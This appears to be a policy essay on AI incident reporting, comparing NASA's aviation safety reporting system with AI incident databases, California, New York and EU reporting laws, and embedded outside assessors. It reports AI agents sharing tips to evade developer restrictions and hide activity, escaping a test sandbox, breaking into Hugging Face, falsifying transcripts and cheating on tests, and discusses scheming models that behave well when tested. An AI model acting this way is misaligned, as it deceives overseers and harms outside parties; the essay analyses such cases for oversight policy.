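The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect the reports itself. It opened a scheme in 1975 but received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, told the association that the airline pilots' union had objected to the FAA receiving the reports. The objection was reasonable, because the FAA could suspend a pilot's licence over a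 mistake the pilot had reported.

The FAA turned to NASA, which already studied human error in flight and had no power to punish pilots. ASRS began work in April 1976. The FAA funds it, but NASA pays for the director, and NASA (2017) says this protects the system's independence. The FAA also can't see who sent an ordinary report, so funding the system gives it little power over the people who use it.

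Many airlines run their own reporting schemes. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2001 arguing for confidential reporting, acknowledges that these schemes can collect more detail about one company's problems and lead to cheaper solutions. But fear of liability can distort an internal inquiry, and a company may be tempted to suppress findings that make it look bad. Even when a company investigates honestly, other companies benefit only if somebody passes the information on, as United's warning showed. OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment has the same limitation, because OpenAI's staff decide which cases other developers hear about.

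### What people get in return for reporting

Anyone may send a report to ASRS. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, or 53 per cent. Pilots in general aviation, which includes private flying, sent 1,418, and flight attendants sent 1,302. Most of the rest came from controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and the military.

The FAA offers two protections, which it sets out in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). It will not use a report, or anything derived from one, to take action against anybody, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It may still learn of the same mistake in another way, for instance from a controller. In that case it can formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

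- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A detachable strip lets pilots prove that they reported in time without NASA keeping a list of names. The strip carries the pilot's name and contact details, and NASA stamps it with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. However, NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them. The FAA says that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

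Connell said that about 42 per cent of ASRS reports had nothing to do with breaking a rule, which suggests that pilots do not use the system only to escape punishment.

### From a wrong altitude to a corrected chart

In *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2021), Becky Hooey, the system's director, describes a case that resembles TWA 514. A crew descending towards an unfamiliar airport noticed that their chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet where it should have given 3,000. They confirmed the error, which another crew might have missed, reprogrammed the flight computer on the way down and later filed a report.

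Two analysts read every report within five working days. Hooey says all the expert analysts have at least 10 years' experience as flight crew, controllers, dispatchers or mechanics, although in 2018 some young pilots from a local university helped with the first screening. The analysts decide how urgent the hazard is and look for other reports of the same event. If a pilot and a controller both describe a near-collision, the analysts combine their accounts into one record.

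Some reports then get a fuller analysis. An analyst classifies the event using standard categories, may telephone the reporter to clear up anything confusing, and removes identifying details. Removing these details takes expertise, because an unusual aircraft at a small airport can identify a crew almost as surely as a name. In the public database, the code "ZZZ" replaces an airport's name. After a final check that the classification is accurate, NASA destroys the original report.

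Analysts don't have to wait for all this before acting on an urgent hazard. They can send an anonymised alert to whoever can correct the problem, as an Alert Bulletin if time is critical and as a For Your Information notice if it is not. The publisher of the faulty chart replied that it had missed that altitude in an earlier revision, had already issued a notice of the change, and would revise the two charts within two weeks.

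ASRS has no authority to make anyone respond, so its influence depends on other organisations. When a pilot reported that the wings of an aircraft with add-on winglets had oscillated after light turbulence, the FAA searched for similar cases, found about 40 and began a formal safety review. Organisations outside aviation can also act on an alert. AOPA reports that pilots complained of blinding glare from a solar power plant in the Californian desert, and that the plant's mirrors were eventually turned to a safer position after an ASRS alert reached the state's energy commission.

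NASA chose most of these examples to show the system working, and doesn't say what share of alerts lead to a change. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The system is fairly cheap. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA put the cost of processing aviation reports at about $3 million a year and expected up to 126,000 of them, or about $24 each. Airlines forward about 85 per cent of these from their own schemes, so the system depends as much on airlines' willingness to share reports as on pilots' willingness to write them.

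### Why the reports can't show how often something happens

The number of reports depends on two things:

reports = events × share of events that people report

Suppose there are 1,000 near-collisions in one year and 800 the next. If people report 10 per cent of them in the first year and 20 per cent in the second, ASRS will receive 100 reports and then 160. Reports will have risen by 60 per cent even though near-collisions fell by 20 per cent. Someone who saw only the reports could not tell this from a real increase in near-collisions.

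The real figures are ambiguous in the same way. Reports to ASRS fell 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. Monthly reports have grown from about 400 in the early days to more than 10,000, but this doesn't mean flying has become more dangerous, since people know and trust the system better and airlines have made reporting easier by forwarding reports.

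The people who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are not a random sample. Someone who fears a penalty has more reason to report than someone who just saw something odd, and some groups hardly know the system exists. FAA guidance therefore advises against using the database to work out trends or distributions. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the reports are also unverified. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

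Investigators can estimate what share of incidents is reported when they have a second source to compare with the reports. Wei and Heim, whose work on incident reporting appears below, cite a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA through its various reporting systems. AI companies' own logs could serve as a second source, but outsiders usually can't see them.

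### What the AI databases collect

The best-known AI equivalent is the AI Incident Database, maintained by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, usually as news coverage, and editors decide which to publish. Most of the top contributors come from civil society rather than AI companies.

The editors group coverage of the same event under one incident. ASRS analysts also match reports of the same event, but those reports can come from separate witnesses, such as a pilot and a controller, while five news articles may all depend on a single witness or on one another. GeekWire's account of the Kiro outage at Amazon, for example, relied on four anonymous people who had spoken to the Financial Times. Grouping articles prevents one event from being counted several times, but it doesn't make the original information more reliable.

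Incidents are also hard to classify. An editor recording the cause of the Amazon outage could name the AI agent, as the newspaper's sources did, or a user's mistake, as the company did. Wei and Heim, citing work by the database's editors, report that the field has not agreed on how to categorise or investigate incidents. ASRS analysts also make judgements, but they share a taxonomy, come from the profession they study and can phone the person who was there.

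Two other projects rely more heavily on automation. The OECD's monitor, launched in 2023, searches the web for media reports of AI incidents and classifies them. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. Software can process far more articles than volunteer editors can, and fatigue doesn't affect how it applies its categories. But it can't supply facts the journalists didn't have, and the totals still depend on which incidents the press finds interesting enough to cover.

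Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Message Incoming*, a proposal for a government reporting system, that media reports probably cover only a small fraction of incidents. They also call the OECD's categories inadequate. They think these projects are better at holding developers publicly to account than at giving officials the information they need. Wei and Heim, however, doubt that a database alone can do much for accountability beyond making people aware of harm. This seems the safer conclusion, since a company can ignore a public record of its failure.

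### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) sets out seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. ASRS and the AI Incident Database look similar on some and very different on others.

| Dimension | ASRS | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Mostly flight crews, to NASA | Members of the public, to a non-profit's editors |
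| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and people's rights, for example a wrongful arrest |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents | Mostly events that made the news |
| Obligation to report | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Known to NASA at first, then deleted | Often public, and the database has a leaderboard of submitters |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, research and a public database | A public database |

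The policy goal of an incident reporting system affects most of its other design choices. Learning depends on people admitting mistakes, so a system built for it offers protection from punishment, while accountability requires naming whoever was responsible. Wei and Heim find that few systems achieve both, because a promise of confidentiality helps with learning but hinders accountability. They suggest that a government that wants both may have to build two systems.

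Near misses are much more common than disasters and may have the same causes. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. A database that depends on the news mostly records incidents that did harm, since journalists have little reason to write about something that nearly happened, even if they hear of it.

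### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in American nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Eight of the nine relied on more than independent databases. Regulators usually run the mandatory reporting systems for companies, and they generally handle reports from employees and the public too. When an agency without regulatory powers receives the reports, the system is generally meant for learning and does not punish people. Regulators may have a motive to avoid collecting reports if a long list of incidents would make them look ineffective.

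Several industries take reports from many kinds of people. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and poison control centres all provide information about harm from pesticides, because none of them sees the whole problem. In a longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim note that the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation employees. They expect AI to need something similar, since a developer, a company that builds a product on the developer's model and a person harmed by the product may each know different facts about what happened.

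Vague definitions make it easier for companies to avoid reporting problems. When the American road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, carmakers gave it misleading answers or denied that a problem concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the issue it had disputed. AI companies could do the same if definitions let them describe an agent's break-in as a testing error or as research, which is how OpenAI described the wiki posts.

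Rail is the most useful comparison because its regulator tried to copy ASRS with a confidential scheme, also run by NASA, that had similar forms and protections. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. NASA expects about 4,000 railway reports a year, compared with up to 126,000 from aviation. A trusted operator was evidently not enough to make the scheme work as well in rail. Wei and Heim attribute the difference to a lack of industry support, whereas the FAA had involved airlines and unions early in the design of ASRS.

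Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting, so their comparison can't show how often such systems fail. They also did not weigh the benefits against the costs. Still, the rail scheme is a reason not to assume that AI companies would take part just because pilots do.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

ASRS depends on pilots holding licences, because the FAA can reward a report by waiving a penalty. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal, which happened to the three researchers at OpenAI, or a lawsuit for revealing secrets. An AI reporting scheme would have to protect people from their employers, which the FAA's waiver does not do.

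This would also change the character of the scheme. NASA says that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. A pilot who reports misreading a chart accuses nobody, and the airline may be glad to learn of it, whereas an engineer who reports that managers ignored an alarm is making an accusation that the company will want to answer. The two kinds of report probably need different handling, even if the same person could write both.

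Users differ from pilots even more, because pilots have trained for years, share a technical vocabulary and know what a normal flight looks like. Someone whose chatbot has behaved strangely may not know whether the model, the app or their own instruction caused it. Wei and Heim warn that complaints about products could overwhelm a system meant for hazards. User reports would still be valuable for harms that only users see, such as flattery or encouragement of a delusion, but analysts would have to discard many more of them.

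AI reports are also harder to anonymise than aviation reports. ASRS can delete an airline's name and leave an account that might fit dozens of airlines, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. If a report described 1,200 agents that had built a message board during a hacking test, most specialists would guess which company it came from, and colleagues might guess who wrote it. Analysts could remove more detail, but other developers need some of that detail to recognise the same problem in their own systems.

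Aviation reports are widely useful because airlines share equipment. Every airline flying to an airport, for example, uses the same runway. AI companies build much of their own infrastructure and compete intensely, which may make them reluctant to share reports. But they have some things in common, including public tests such as ExploitGym. A warning that agents had tried to cheat when its tasks seemed impossible would have been useful to anyone planning to run it, and need not have revealed how OpenAI trains its models.

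The aviation model is best suited to gathering information about human decisions, which existing AI records cover least. An AI agent's actions and written reasoning are kept in a transcript, so investigators often don't need anyone to volunteer what the agent did. But they can't learn from a transcript why on-call staff at OpenAI let the hacking test continue on 27 June. ASRS specialises in this kind of information, with reporters explaining what they saw, what they assumed and why the decision seemed sensible at the time.

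If someone at OpenAI had disagreed with the June decision and reported it to an AI version of ASRS that day, analysts working to ASRS's timetable would have read the report in early July, several days before the attack on Hugging Face. An alert might have made the company's senior security staff aware of the message board, which the leaders handling the July response did not know about. Both the employee and the analysts would have had to recognise the danger. No analysts have 10 years' experience of such agents yet, because the agents are so new.

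A database built from press reports could not have helped at that point, because it could not have recorded the episode until Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The news also would not have led its editors to the incidents that OpenAI reportedly disclosed to California's attorney general but had not made public.

### Proposals for a confidential AI hub

Croxton and colleagues propose an AI Incident Reporting Hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency. They chose NIST because it works closely with companies but doesn't regulate them, which is much the same reason that the FAA chose NASA. NIST also has experience analysing software vulnerabilities. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report incidents and hazards voluntarily, and could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff. The public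 would see less detail than the government.

The proposal includes an incentive that, for people without licences, could work better than a waiver. A company that contributed reports might get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's, but it would lose that advantage if it refused to let the hub share a redacted version of its own report. This would give developers a commercial reason to join, although a developer that expected more incidents than its competitors might still prefer to stay out.

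Croxton and colleagues estimate that a voluntary reporting hub would cost $10–25 million a year, several times what NASA spends on processing aviation reports. Congress would probably have to provide the money. Members of Congress have introduced bills to create or explore voluntary AI reporting at NIST, and a few jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, have made some reports mandatory. A voluntary hub would mainly add near misses and doubts that fall below the legal threshold for mandatory reporting.

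The plan is weakest on what happens to a report after it is submitted. The hub's staff could pass incidents to the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission, which can both take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues say the government should limit retribution against organisations that report voluntarily, but don't say how. The FAA's rules are much firmer, because they forbid the regulator to use a report in enforcement and withhold the reporter's name from it. A company lawyer comparing the two would probably advise against reporting anything serious to the hub.

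They also want the hub to receive complaints from whistleblowers, who would be legally protected from retaliation. That protection would matter even for less hostile reports. OpenAI's employees are already allowed to take concerns to a regulator, but an agency chosen because it does not regulate might not count as one. A law would have to settle whether it does. The law could also give NIST the confidential reports about mistakes and near misses, and send accusations of misconduct to an agency that can investigate them. An engineer could then describe a bad decision, including their own, without starting a case against the company.

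## What reporting laws require

Developers of the most advanced AI models must already report some incidents to public authorities in California and the European Union, and New York will add a similar duty on 1 January 2027. Unlike the voluntary schemes, these laws carry fines, but they cover fewer incidents than one might expect. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the Hugging Face breach as one of the first publicly disclosed cases of AI models attacking another company on their own, but a California official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

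### The duties in California, New York and Europe

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the news site Forkast. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

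- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or from someone changing or stealing them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

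A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

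New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave it its final form and became law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). The main difference is the deadline. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators won the stricter rule, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

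The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines. OpenAI has signed the whole code, and the code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and code of practice |
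|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
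| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the freedom of information law | Reports go to the authorities, not the public |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

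Both states require faster reporting when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no fine under these provisions if they fail to report. The penalties are also small, since a $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue even for a company just over the threshold.

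Reports under the EU code must be much more detailed than those under the state laws. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, a report must include a timeline, the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and any corrective action. The company must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It must also look for incidents in the press, in research papers and in public databases. California's reporting form has to cover only the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

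These laws filled a gap in companies' own practice. In its 2025 review, the Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents.

### The three incidents under each law

The table applies the rules to three cases from earlier sections as if all the laws had been in force at the time. In fact, the RAISE Act wasn't in force for any of the three, and none of the laws applied when OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025.

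| Case | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki posts | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Fit no category clearly |
| Hugging Face breach | Not reportable, according to the state, but the law is unclear | Equally unclear | Probably reportable within 5 days |
| Tumbler Ridge account, before the shooting | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

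The wiki posts hurt nobody, so under the state laws only the deception rule could apply. The agents had shared tips on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing, which looks like deception aimed at their developer. But cheating on timed look-up exercises probably did not show a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, and neither state defines how large the increase must be.

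If the posts did qualify, and OpenAI discovered them on 21 June, when visitors from its network began browsing the wiki, the deadline would have been 24 June in New York and 6 July in California, five days before the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web points out that in Europe, an episode with no security breach and no measurable harm falls outside the code's categories. A regulator might disagree if it regarded the agents' tampering with the website as a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes.

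The Hugging Face breach is a harder case under the state laws. SB 53 lists cyberattacks that no human directed, but the known damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His conclusion is easier to accept for the rule about harm than for the rule about deception, which doesn't require actual harm. The agents had escaped their test environment, and some had falsified parts of their transcripts. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. LawAI, a legal research organisation, calls the answer "far from clear".

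OpenAI had evidence on 21 July that its models were responsible. If the breach was reportable, OpenAI had until 5 August to report it in California, and would have had until 24 July under New York's rule. The European deadline was probably 26 July, since breaking into another company's servers most naturally counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act regulates models on the European market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage, though the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

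OpenAI announced its involvement in the attack the same day, so a report would not have informed the public any sooner. But it could have disclosed the earlier warnings, which OpenAI's first statement left out. A company could complete California's form without mentioning such warnings. It would be much harder to leave them out of the chain of events and root-cause analysis that the EU code requires.

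The Tumbler Ridge account would not have been reportable in either state, because the danger came from a person and not from a model acting on its own or escaping control. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident, and an imminent threat from a user is not enough. The European duty concerns harm that has already happened, so a report would have come too late to prevent the shooting in February 2026. OpenAI might have had up to 10 days to report the shooting if its model had contributed to the deaths, but ChatGPT's contribution is disputed, and it is unclear whether a shooting in Canada counts under European law.

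OpenAI now wants California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description fits the Hugging Face breach well, but probably not the wiki posts, and certainly not the Tumbler Ridge account. The proposal as quoted is about monitoring, so legislators would still have to add a duty to report what developers find.

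State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have gone further from the start. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### What the authorities do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every critical incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public. SB 53 doesn't specify what a review should establish, and it gives the Office no power to question a company's staff or inspect its records. The Office can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security.

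Little is public about who does this work. The reporting portal is on Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The centre's main task is to make cyber incidents less likely and less severe, according to the statute reproduced on the legal reference site Counsel Stack. Its staff should therefore understand an AI agent that breaks into servers, but assessing a model that deceives its developers or helps someone make a biological weapon requires other expertise.

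The Office was still settling basic procedures late in the law's first year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the design choices facing the state. The Office has since hired at least one AI policy specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report while at the University of Oxford.

New York is setting up an office specifically for the RAISE Act, and large developers will share its costs. The office may adopt further rules, for example to require more information after an incident. It must also consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers for penalties.

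Neither state has to publish individual reports. From 1 January 2027 California's Office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York must start a year later and include any changes it recommends to the law. Since only a few companies build models of this size, officials may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying them.

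No public figures show how many incident reports California has received, if any. The portal's web page gives no count, and the state's first annual report isn't due until January. The European Commission has acknowledged receiving a report about the wiki posts. New York's duty to report hasn't begun. If California's first total is zero, it could mean that nothing serious happened, that the threshold was too high or that companies failed to report.

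SB 53 also helps the state learn of incidents that a company doesn't report. It protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for updates on a safety concern. An on-call engineer whose job doesn't include managing these risks might not qualify for the new protection, but California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of violations.

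### The argument for combining three kinds of reporting

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a plan for a wider system in March 2024, before any of these state laws existed. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from people and groups with relevant knowledge, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. All three kinds of report would go to bodies outside the companies and follow the same minimum standards. An independent board would investigate the most serious incidents.

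Dixon and Frase argue that each kind of reporting misses things when used alone. They draw on three other sectors:

- in health care, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could properly compare;
- in transport, investigation boards find the root causes of accidents, and safety measures follow from their findings;
- in cybersecurity, the American government moved from voluntary standards to mandatory reporting in selected areas.

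This evidence supports some parts of the plan better than others. The health-care experience is a good reason for common standards. The transport example mainly supports investigating accidents, however they are reported. The change in cybersecurity policy suggests that officials found voluntary standards insufficient, but it is not evidence that mandatory reporting has reduced attacks.

AI incident reporting has already had health care's problem of incompatible records, on a small scale. In 2023 the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, and a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had more than 1,100 entries on incidents and controversies. The two define harm differently and record different information, so researchers can't simply combine them to count incidents or identify trends.

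California's law includes most of a hybrid system. Frontier developers must report critical incidents, and the state encourages them to report incidents involving less powerful models. Anyone can use the portal, but the provision for public reports is weak. If the researchers who found the wiki posts had used the portal, they would have had to explain why the incident qualified without seeing OpenAI's records, and the Office could have left their report unread. California also has no investigation board. Such a board could have examined OpenAI's decision to let the hacking test continue in June, which the outside investigators' agreed scope didn't cover.

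### Kolt and colleagues' plan for sharing reports

Under the state laws, information goes mainly from companies to government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that some of it also go to other developers and independent experts. Three of the paper's ten authors did this work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects a developer's point of view.

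The reported information would fall into three categories. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details about how developers train and use their models. Governments, participating developers, and experts in universities and civil society would all receive information about risks and harms, including near misses, and about safeguards, including cases where a company's internal procedures failed or it didn't adopt them. The June decision at OpenAI would fit the safeguards category. A government that received such a report could ask the developer for more information, consult specialists, order further safety tests or recommend new rules.

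To encourage companies to take part, Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity, so that only developers that share information receive it from others. Croxton and colleagues suggested a similar incentive for their voluntary hub. But a developer that refused to share would also miss warnings about dangers in its own models, and the public would bear part of the risk. An exception for urgent warnings would largely solve this problem.

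According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a private agreement, made through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement in practice.

### Too many reports, or reports with little in them

Companies may object that a lower threshold would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, but that depends on how low it is. Even if the roughly 80 incidents cited in California's lawsuit had all occurred in one year, they would have produced fewer than two reports a week, which a small office could handle. If developers had to report every instance of misalignment, a large one might have tens of thousands to report. The state could require individual reports when an agent leaves its permitted environment or affects an outsider,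 and regular totals for everything else.

New York's reasonable-belief standard will probably bring in some reports of incidents that turn out to be minor. This is a small drawback, because developers can amend a report later and the state can hear about serious incidents while there is still time to act. California's 15-day deadline starts only when a company discovers that a critical safety incident has occurred, which gives it little reason to reach that conclusion quickly.

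Legal caution is a bigger problem. Because a report may reach an attorney general who can sue, company lawyers have good reason to keep it short and vague. New York's legislators tried to reduce this fear of lawsuits. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) notes that the governor wanted companies to be able to qualify their liability when they report. Under the final law, a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. This may make companies more willing to report early, but it could also lead them to fill their reports with disclaimers.

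Aviation deals with the same fear by promising not to use confidential reports to punish people. Extending that promise to mandatory reports would make it harder to hold companies to account for serious harm. It would be better to require specific facts that are hard to state vaguely, such as when anyone at the company first noticed the behaviour, what they did about it and who allowed the work to continue. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague report may be neither.

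A detailed report is of little use to an agency that can't understand it or act on it. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving reports needs secure systems, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. They expect these to take governments considerable time and talent to develop, and suggest sending different kinds of report to different specialist agencies. California lets its Office forward reports to other agencies, though SB 53 doesn't require those agencies to respond. New York's levy on developers should help to pay for specialists, but the state's financial regulator will have to compete for them with the companies whose reports they would read.

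## Outside assessors inside the companies

An authority that receives an incident report usually knows only what the company has written in it. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to bring in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with inside access to a company's models, records or staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Altman made OpenAI's promise on 12 September, when he said that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems.

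Anthropic gave more detail on what this would involve. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Employees who notice an odd result can often ask a colleague or search old messages without first agreeing with anyone on what they are looking for, a freedom that critics later found missing at OpenAI.

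On 29 September the heads of six companies, including both of these, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it, and it is less specific about access than Altman's pledge. In November, OpenAI announced its first agreements with assessors and linked them to the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that the announcement did not mention the pledge and suspects that the company is retreating from it.

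### Why outsiders want to see the training

Since GPT-4, outside groups have tested OpenAI's models before release. They worked under tight contracts, some of which OpenAI quoted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors needed written approval to publish anything. What they learned from an unreleased model was confidential, as were the contract terms.

These assessors mostly examined a model that was nearly finished. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues that testing at that stage will not be enough. A scheming model might behave well whenever it recognises a test, and Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that recognising a test may change how models act. Apollo wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", which would cover intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards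 used in training, and the way the developer responded to warning signs.

Apollo intends to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face breach supports its argument. A test of the finished research model could have shown that it cheated, but only the training records showed that OpenAI had rewarded it for similar cheating.

### The four agreements of November 2026

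OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' statements set out different terms for each organisation.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and intermediate versions, training data, records of flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details |
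| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential details |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, safety case documents | One report, about released models only |
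| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work goes on, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the largest team for which either side has given a size. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) promises six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days. The three investigators of the Hugging Face breach had at most 18 between them on OpenAI's premises. Apollo's team will test four claims:

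- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls;
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose that a model makes *n* attempts and that monitors catch each one with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that OpenAI's records show no attempts at all is:

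P(clean record) = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If a model has made five attempts, monitors that catch 90 per cent of attempts have a one in 100,000 chance of missing them all. If the monitors catch only 10 per cent, the chance is 59 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why an assessor can't report that nothing happened just because the logs show no attempts.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet decided what it will cover.

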